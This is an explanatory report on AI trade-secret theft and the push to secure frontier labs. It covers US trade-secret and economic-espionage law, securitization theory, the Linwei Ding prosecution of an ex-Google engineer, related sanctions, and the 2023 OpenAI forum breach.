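# AI trade-secret espionage cases and the push to secure frontier labs like state secrets

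## What are AI trade secrets, economic espionage and securitization?

An AI trade secret is unpublished information about how to build or run an AI system. It is valuable because competitors don't have it, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Many of the most valuable ones belong to frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the limit of current ability. US law punishes the theft of any trade secret, and punishes it more heavily, as economic espionage, when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

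Since 2023, advocates of tighter security at AI labs have used a handful of thefts and break-ins at AI companies to make a political argument. They say foreign intelligence services, above all China's, will take the technology unless the labs get something like the protection that governments give to state secrets. Officials decide what to classify, who may see it, and which rooms and networks may hold it, whereas a company makes those choices for its own trade secrets and can relax them when secrecy gets in the way of work. Scholars of international relations use the word "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures against it.

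### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. RAND, an American research organization, focused on weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* because they embody the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led that work, cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids those costs and also escapes the owner's control, since a lab can filter a customer's requests or close an account but can't do either to a copy on someone else's machines. The weights alone don't teach the thief how to make the next model, though *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out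 that they can reveal some of the methods behind the current one.

Model weights are hard to steal because they are very large files on central servers, where engineers can limit and monitor outgoing traffic. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimates that a thief would have to move about two terabytes a month to steal a frontier model's weights. Dean puts the most useful algorithmic secrets of the past month at one kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph of text.

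Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models, such as a way to keep a huge training run stable or a recipe for mixing data. A rival that obtains them can get more out of the computers it already has. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using year-old methods needs almost three times the computing power for the same result. The trend includes published progress, so it overstates what a thief would gain from the secret methods alone.

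These methods leak far more easily than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal one in a conversation or conference talk, or by leaving a screen in view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways the methods could leak. The experts they consulted rated those that exploit people and sloppy procedure as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company have broad access to such methods and could probably reproduce them from memory, and thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain something important. These are all expert judgements about what could happen, not counts of actual leaks.

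Designs for chips and computing clusters describe the machines used to train AI models. The best-documented example is the set of files that Linwei Ding took from Google while he was an engineer there. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The release does not list model weights among them. Designs like these could save a thief years of engineering and, in time, reduce the need to buy from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. But the thief would still need a factory that can make the chips and the money to build and run the cluster. Two thousand pages of engineering documents are too much to memorize but easy to copy to a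 memory stick or, as in Ding's case, a personal cloud account.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking any of these things, by training its own model on the original's answers. The industry calls this distillation.

### Two crimes that differ by one beneficiary

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and both use the same definition of a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, lists three conditions in its model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

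The "reasonable measures" requirement is fairly easy to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites court decisions that count confidentiality agreements, locked rooms, guards and need-to-know limits as reasonable. In one case, the tyre maker Goodyear had fenced its factory, checked visitors at the gate and forbidden them to take photographs, and the appeals court held that a jury could find these measures reasonable. Such precautions would not keep out a foreign intelligence service, so a lab can have valid trade secrets that a state could easily steal.

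The definition also fits some AI secrets better than others. A fact that an employee memorized at work can be a trade secret, but the skills and talents that the employee developed there cannot. A stolen file of model weights clearly can qualify. When a researcher changes jobs, what they remember about why the last training run succeeded may be a trade secret or part of their skill. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Justice Department manual that advises prosecutors to look for tangible evidence of copying, because without it a defendant can claim to have had the same idea independently.

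The table compares the two offences as the U.S. Code, under *Economic espionage* and the section after it, defines them.

| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to gain | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of gain | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| The thief's state of mind about the gain | Intends it, or knows it will follow | Intends it |
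| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The thief intends it, or knows it will follow |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine per count, individuals | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine per count, organizations | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

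The $250,000 figure comes from the general federal statute on fines, because § 1832 sets no maximum fine for individuals. That statute also lets a court exceed the usual maximum fine for either offence, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. People who try or conspire to commit either crime face the same penalties as people who succeed.

Both sections forbid the same acts: stealing, copying, downloading, uploading, passing on or knowingly receiving the secret. Espionage is easier to prove in two respects, because prosecutors need not show that the thief expected to hurt the owner or that the secret was related to commerce. But they must show a connection to a foreign government, which ordinary theft does not require. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction on *Theft of Trade Secrets* lists four elements, none of which involves a foreign government. Its instruction on *Economic Espionage*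 repeats the statute's definition of a "foreign instrumentality" as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, so a private company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese.

Economic espionage does not require that the foreign government actually benefit, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that it would. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that China's government would benefit, and let the theft counts stand. A verdict of trade-secret theft establishes that an insider, someone to whom the company gave access,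 took secrets out, but not whether a state was behind the theft or would have benefited from it.

### Securitization

Securitization theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* is the founding text of the Copenhagen School. Earlier security scholars asked which threats were real and how serious they were. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept the idea that security concerns survival, but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they studied how people come to treat an issue as a matter of life and death. This can happen in any of five sectors: military, political, economic, societal or environmental.

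Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something's survival is under threat. The theory calls the threatened thing the referent object, which may be a state, an economy or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, measures become possible that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy, compulsion or spending without the usual debate. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later wording by Buzan and Wæver in which the purpose of the claim is to make way for "urgent and exceptional measures". The theory treats the claim as a speech act, meaning that saying it is itself an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes a passage from the book that compares it to placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. A claim that the audience ignores is only an attempt, called a "securitizing move".

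Securitization theory describes how a claim that something is a threat gains acceptance, whether the claim is true, false or exaggerated. Calling an issue securitized therefore does not imply that the threat is imaginary.

*Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a clear example of securitization applied to AI. Aschenbrenner complains that the labs judge their security against "random tech startups" rather than "key national defense projects", and argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will be "utterly decisive" in military competition between states. Aschenbrenner is the speaker, and the referent object is the country's ability to hold its own against its rivals. The audience is harder to define because it includes both lab executives, who can change their own practices, and officials and legislators,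 who alone can commit the state.

Official statements about the Ding case fit the definition less well. After the verdict, and before the judge overturned half of it, an assistant attorney general said in the Justice Department's release that Ding had put US "technological leadership and competitiveness at risk". A country can lose its technological lead and still survive, and competitiveness is a normal subject of economic policy. The statement is securitizing only if its audience already believes something like Aschenbrenner's premise that whoever leads in AI will dominate militarily.

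Scholars have since disagreed about whether securitization requires a break with ordinary politics, as the Copenhagen School held. Others, often grouped as the Paris School, hold that an issue can also become a security matter through routine, as agencies extend their vetting, surveillance and paperwork to it without anyone declaring an emergency. An indictment under a 1996 law is ordinary politics by the Copenhagen standard, but in the Paris School's view, a run of such indictments may be how an issue becomes a security matter.

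### Hardening without securitization

Hardening means taking practical steps to make a lab harder to steal from, such as limiting access, vetting staff, guarding rooms and monitoring what leaves the network. A company can take most of these steps for commercial reasons, without invoking national security. Google had commercial reasons to protect the chip blueprints in the Ding case, some of which Reuters reported were meant to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

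Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade protection for algorithmic secrets on five levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. The levels show roughly how far a company can go on its own. Levels one and two are ordinary good practice. A company could probably adopt level three, which includes formal classification of data and a programme against insider threats, and still operate like a normal company. Levels four and five include rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and the authors think some of this may be impossible without the state's help. Advocates of such measures have to persuade a government to act. They can do this by claiming that national survival is at stake, but there are other ways, since governments also routinely help private firms with security.

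A government can also treat AI theft as a national threat without making the labs any harder to rob. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that the United States had sanctioned five entities with ties to Ding. Sanctions may deter future buyers of stolen files, but they do not protect the files themselves. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important needs in AI security, and the answers included both deterrence and direct protection. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which only a government could carry out, ranked first for importance. Special hardware that protects weights and code while a computer is using them, which a lab could install by itself, ranked fourth.

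### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: A hacker breaches OpenAI; the public learns of it the following year.
- April 2023: Ding ends about a year of uploading Google's confidential files to a personal account.
- December 2023: Ding downloads the files to a personal computer, then resigns from Google within two weeks.
- March 2024: A grand jury indicts Ding.
- 2024: RAND publishes *Securing AI Model Weights*, and Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
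- February 2025: A new indictment charges Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.
- 29 January 2026: A jury in San Francisco convicts Ding on all fourteen counts.
- July 2026: Gekker and colleagues publish their ranking of AI security priorities.
- 20 August 2026: Judge Chhabria acquits Ding of economic espionage and upholds the seven theft convictions.
- October 2026: The State Department sanctions Ding's business network while Ding appeals, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

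## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and what did the court find?

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs the company's supercomputing data centres, mostly on helping graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers buy, run machine-learning work efficiently. Google let him read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software and about the AI models that run on them. The criminal case was about what he did with those documents.

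### How Ding copied the files

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the revised charges that a grand jury approved that February, gives the fullest account of the method. On 21 May 2022 Ding began copying material from internal documents into Apple Notes on his Google laptop. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google had software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors say that copying the material into Apple Notes first helped Ding avoid immediate detection. He continued uploading from time to time until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors dated the crimes to a slightly narrower period, from 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023, and the April date later determined the outcome of half the case.

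Press reports and official statements give very different figures for how much Ding took, mostly because they count different things. Prosecutors said he took 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They asked the jury to treat only 105 of those documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict refers to "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets, which is probably the length of those 105 documents.

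Before the trial, prosecutors gave lower figures, first more than 500 files and then, in the 2025 indictment, more than 1,000. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

### The seven categories of secret

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories:

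1. The detailed specifications of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself. They cover the chip's main processor, a unit for a specialized kind of calculation, and its links to memory and to other chips.
2. The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, of the machines that hold them, and of the larger systems that Google builds from those machines.
3. The software that manages TPUs and divides work among large groups of them.
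4. The design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems. Google buys the GPUs from another company, so these secrets concern what it built around them.
5. The software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them.
6. The specifications of a Google-designed chip component for its SmartNIC, a network card that takes networking work off a server's main processor and moves data quickly across large networks.
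7. The software that runs on the SmartNIC.

None of the categories covers model weights or Google's methods for training its Gemini models. Ding's job also gave him access to information about AI models, but the charges concern only the infrastructure Google uses to train and run them.

The two sides at trial disputed how much these documents were worth to a competitor. Expert witnesses for the government testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which Google had spent more than ten years developing. Lora Krsulich, a lawyer for Ding, compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent building the infrastructure. Both can be true, since a document can save an engineer years and still be useless to a company that can't afford the chips. The jury agreed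 with the government that the documents' secrecy gave them economic value.

### A second career in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that wanted to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicate that the chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time) plus a bonus and shares. Ding didn't tell Google about the offer and kept working there. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and from about December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

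By the end of May 2023 Ding was running Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a company he had founded with Rongshu's chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they function as one computer. Prosecutors described Google's version as the "brain" of its data centres. Zhisuan's planned product was similar to what Ding worked on at Google, and even more similar to what some of the documents in his cloud account described.

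On 30 May Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a training programme for start-ups. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan, and on 20 November Ding signed over a seven per cent stake to one of its affiliates in return for capital. Four days later he pitched the company at the programme's Demo Day in Beijing, telling investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology. The Wire China (2026), which followed the trial, calls this the most important presentation of his life. A document he sent to Zhisuan's chat group the following week cited the group's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

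Prosecutors argued that Ding's copying was tied to his fundraising. They said he uploaded roughly 50 of the trade-secret documents in 2022, around the time of the Rongshu job, and a second batch in 2023, when he was setting up Zhisuan. They also said he uploaded more when investors asked for more technical detail.

The evidence of links to the Chinese state is thinner, and nearly all of it is later. A November 2023 slide presentation to potential investors cited a 2017 notice from China's State Council calling for high-performance computing infrastructure. In December Ding prepared an application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. China uses such plans to attract researchers and engineers from abroad with salaries and research funds. In it, he promised to help give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". An internal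 Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. At the trial prosecutors added evidence that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips. The Justice Department's summary does not make clear whether each project was for one entity or both.

### How Google found out

Google did not notice the main copying for 19 months. It first noticed a separate upload from 2 December 2023, when Ding, then in China, sent more files from Google's network to another personal account. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed an affidavit that he had permanently deleted every non-public document in his possession. He did not mention the 1,000 or more files already in his cloud account, or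 Rongshu and Zhisuan.

Less than a week later, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He downloaded the trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer after the affidavit, less than two weeks before he sent his resignation on 26 December.

Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had appeared on stage in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. The company cut off his network access, locked his laptop, searched his activity logs and found the uploads. Investigators also found security footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. Prosecutors said the employee was a former intern whom Ding had asked to do it.

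Google already had safeguards against some of this. It limited network access for staff who travelled to China, and its systems could raise an alert when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. Prosecutors didn't say in the charging document whether Ding ever triggered an alert. According to them, a public sales pitch exposed him. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and a week later searched the cloud accounts, which still held the files.

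### From four counts to fourteen

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), filed on 5 March, at first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and none of espionage. Officials nonetheless presented the case as part of a contest with China from the first day. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) quotes Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, on the "devastating economic and national security consequences" of such thefts.

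The superseding indictment of 4 February 2025 raised the number of counts to fourteen. Prosecutors charged each of the seven categories twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage, for the same acts on the same dates. The seven new counts therefore depended entirely on Ding's state of mind about the Chinese government. In the section on his intent, prosecutors listed the slide presentation, the talent-plan application and the Zhisuan memo. All three date from November or December 2023, at least six months after the last charged theft.

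Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the charges. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that at a hearing in April 2025, the judge said he was unlikely to do so, but that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He denied the request in June. The ruling, described in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), settled some legal questions that matter for any later AI case.

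Ding's lawyers argued that "espionage" implies a foreign government that sponsors or coordinates the theft. Judge Chhabria answered that the word appears in the section's title, and that nothing in the text requires a government to take part. The lawyers also argued that Ding never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria held that disclosure isn't necessary because intent or knowledge is enough, and he read the word "benefit" broadly.

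At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would amount to the crime if they were true. Chhabria found that the memo about selling to public bodies met that test. He was much more skeptical of the theory that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI goals, writing that the idea that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, and not simply himself through an opportunity it offered, "seems dubious". Prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government itself, not just to China as a country.

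### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in San Francisco in January 2026. Ding's lawyers spent much of their effort disputing that the 105 documents were trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published part of the content in patents. They also mocked the company's labelling, which marked an image of a cartoon "Confidential". Prosecutors had said in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them, which is hard to reconcile with the access the defence described. But Google could still cite guards, badges, logging, confidentiality agreements and training as its "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret.

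On intent, defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", and that the government was asking jurors to speculate about things he had not done. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman said Ding "stole, cheated, and lied" because he wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him.

On 29 January the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, a description that remained accurate for less than seven months.

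### Why the theft counts survived and the espionage counts didn't

In February Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial on every count. In June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and on 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. That intent is enough for trade-secret theft, but Chhabria left the espionage counts for a later decision.

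The difficulty with those counts was one of dates, as the table shows.

| | Google's files | Ding's start-ups | Links to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads the trade secrets to his cloud account | Rongshu offers Ding a post, and he helps it raise money | None that would let a jury infer intent, in the judge's view |
| May to October 2023 | Ding makes a last upload to the same account on 2 May | Ding launches Zhisuan and applies to MiraclePlus | Signs of interest in working with state-controlled bodies appear in September and October |
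| November and December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to another account and downloads the trade secrets to his own computer | Ding pitches to investors, and a MiraclePlus affiliate gets a stake in Zhisuan | Ding cites national policy to investors and prepares the talent-plan application; a memo names state bodies as customers |

Economic espionage requires the guilty state of mind at the time of the theft. At a hearing in June, Judge Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to conclude beyond reasonable doubt from Ding's actions in autumn 2023 that he already intended to benefit a Chinese state body that spring. Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a jury could find Ding had conceived the whole plan, including the partnerships with state bodies, as early as May 2022. Chhabria objected that the government had never linked the two at trial.

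Prosecutors also tried to place the theft closer in time to the evidence of Ding's intent. They pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the documents to his own computer and his interest in state customers was on record. Priedeman called the download a different means of committing the same crime. Chhabria asked how a theft that was complete in April could also have occurred through a download in December. More damagingly, he told prosecutors that they had not argued to the jury that the December download was a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with "a few sentences".

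He may be right that prosecutors caused this problem themselves. The dates in the indictment ended at 17 April, but the espionage statute covers unauthorized downloading, so prosecutors could have tried to charge the December downloading as a separate act. The act and the alleged intent would then have fallen in the same weeks.

Such a charge might well have failed, however. Chhabria was also sceptical of the autumn evidence in his 20 August ruling, which acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government. By the last months of 2023, Chhabria wrote, Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". But selling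 a state agency a better computing platform would benefit the agency as well as the seller, and Chhabria had read "benefit" broadly in 2025. A December charge would therefore have tested how far an intended sale counts as an intended benefit, which the actual case left unresolved.

Ding's lack of success as an entrepreneur also helped him. The judge found that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company off the ground. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the ruling. Incompetence is no defence to a crime of intent, but it makes it harder to infer from a year of uploads that he had a long-term plan to serve a foreign state.

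Judges rarely overrule juries in this way. They may do so only if no reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes Chhabria calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

### Why Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction stood

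Two years earlier, an appeals court in New York had upheld an espionage conviction on facts that look similar. Xiaoqing Zheng was a General Electric engineer who developed seals for steam turbines. From about 2016 to 2018, he launched two turbine businesses in China while sending GE's files to himself and to a co-conspirator there. He concealed the files with encryption and steganography, which hides one file inside another. In 2022, a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but acquitted him of two counts of espionage and two of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice.

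Zheng argued on appeal that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. The court rejected this argument in August 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024). Chhabria interpreted the statute the same way ten months later.

Zheng sought partnerships and funding from Chinese government bodies and universities, according to the summary of the evidence in Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024). Judge Nardini stressed in the court's opinion that Zheng was taking the trade secrets while building up the businesses. Ding was also building a business while he copied from Google, but Chinese state involvement came later.

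The form of the charge may also have mattered. A conspiracy is an agreement that can last for years, so prosecutors don't have to tie guilty intent to each act of copying, but they do have to show that at least one other person shared the plan. They had such a person in Zheng's case. They didn't charge Ding with conspiracy, and the judge's finding that none of his colleagues had government ties suggests they would have struggled to prove one.

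### The sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding on the seven theft counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The lower figure is more likely right, because Miller covers the case for a specialist legal news service and Business Today drew on another outlet's report.

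Federal theft sentences depend heavily on the financial loss the victim suffered or the thief intended. Prosecutors relied on intended loss, but Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause any loss. The defense put the proper range at zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement with no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The judge gave him about twice the top of that range. Zheng, by comparison, had received two years for a single count of conspiracy.

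### Sanctions on Ding's company and its backers

On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus's management company and on three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The government had first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

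Ding's acquittal two months earlier was no obstacle, because the act applies whether or not a foreign government stood to gain. The government also doesn't have to prove its case to a jury first. The State Department declared that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft that occurred on or after 5 January 2023. That date excludes everything Ding uploaded in 2022, leaving the later uploads and the December download. It is doubtful that Zhisuan gained much from any of them, since the judge found that Ding never built a product with the documents.

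Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Treasury's listing, shows that the sanctions freeze property within US reach belonging to MiraclePlus's funds and prohibit nearly all transactions with them except importing goods. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt, and US banks may not lend them more than $10 million in a year. A temporary licence allows some existing business to wind down until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The sanctions may change little for a start-up that never got going, but MiraclePlus has far more to lose because it is an established investor with many other companies to fund.

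The next day, China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's progress in AI came from its own long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

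### The appeals

By October 2026, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex, and the Justice Department was appealing his acquittal on the espionage counts, according to ABC News. The government can appeal the acquittal because it came after a guilty verdict, so a reversal would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. Ding would then be resentenced.

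## What happened in the 2023 OpenAI breach?

Most of what the public knows about the 2023 OpenAI breach comes from one article, which The New York Times published on 4 July 2024, more than a year after the breach. The article relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

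Early in 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

OpenAI later confirmed the general account of the breach. It told Jackson (2024) for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had informed its board and employees, but its statement didn't describe what the hacker took. Other coverage adds little. For example, the Reuters summary in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) attributes every detail of the breach to the Times.

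If the two sources are right about which systems the hacker reached, the hacker almost certainly got no model weights. The hacker could still have found algorithmic secrets, which often appear in staff messages. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so staff may well have been discussing how they had built it, but no one has said so publicly.

### Why OpenAI told its staff but not the public

Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives kept the news private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country, because they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no link to another government.

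The hacker stole no customer data, so nobody outside OpenAI had to change passwords or watch for fraud. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whom to warn, but it has no bearing on how much the stolen information was worth to a competitor or a government.

OpenAI's belief that the hacker was a private individual is harder to assess, because the sources didn't explain what it was based on. A private individual can sell stolen files to a state, and some states hire hackers who appear to be working for themselves. OpenAI's conclusion may still have been correct, but the FBI has counterintelligence information that a company lacks, so by not calling it, OpenAI gave up what was probably the best check on that conclusion.

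The public doesn't know who the hacker was, how they got in, which discussions they read, whether anyone else received the information, or exactly when in "early" 2023 the breach happened.

### How a forum breach became a story about China

The Times reported that the news made some OpenAI employees fear that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger national security. The breach gives that fear some support, since a foreign intelligence service could presumably have read the forum if a lone hacker could, but it isn't evidence that one had tried.

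The newspaper's headline nonetheless mentioned China, though the hacker had no known connection to it. A shorter version of the article, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), dropped China from the headline. As evidence that the fear was reasonable, the article cited a different case, in which Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems to attack US government networks. It also quoted Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who said that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. She was referring to mid-2024 models, which were far weaker than today's.

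The dispute inside OpenAI centred on Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023 he sent members of the board a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Executives had treated the breach as a company matter, but he wanted the board to see OpenAI's security as a national concern.

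### Did the breach prompt the memo?

Press accounts usually say that the breach prompted Aschenbrenner's memo. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, writes that it "led" him to send the memo. Aschenbrenner described a different order of events to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, a month before the Times article. He said he wrote the memo first and showed it to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. He said "a major security incident occurred" a few weeks later, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

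Aschenbrenner didn't say what the incident was, and the dates make it hard to accept the Times's interpretation that it was the forum breach. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company had dealt with that breach and informed the board "before he joined the company". This fits Aschenbrenner's statement to Patel that OpenAI dismissed him "right before my cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest, normally after a year. His dismissal in April 2024 therefore suggests that he joined after April 2023, by which time executives had told staff about the breach. He could not have written an internal memo a few weeks before a breach that happened before he joined.

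Either Aschenbrenner was talking about a later incident that nobody has publicly identified, or somebody has the chronology wrong. A note at the end of Patel's transcript says only that an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant. Bourgeois seems to have assumed he meant the forum breach, since she said he had mischaracterized it. The Star's version leaves out her remark about when he joined, so its readers would not have noticed a problem.

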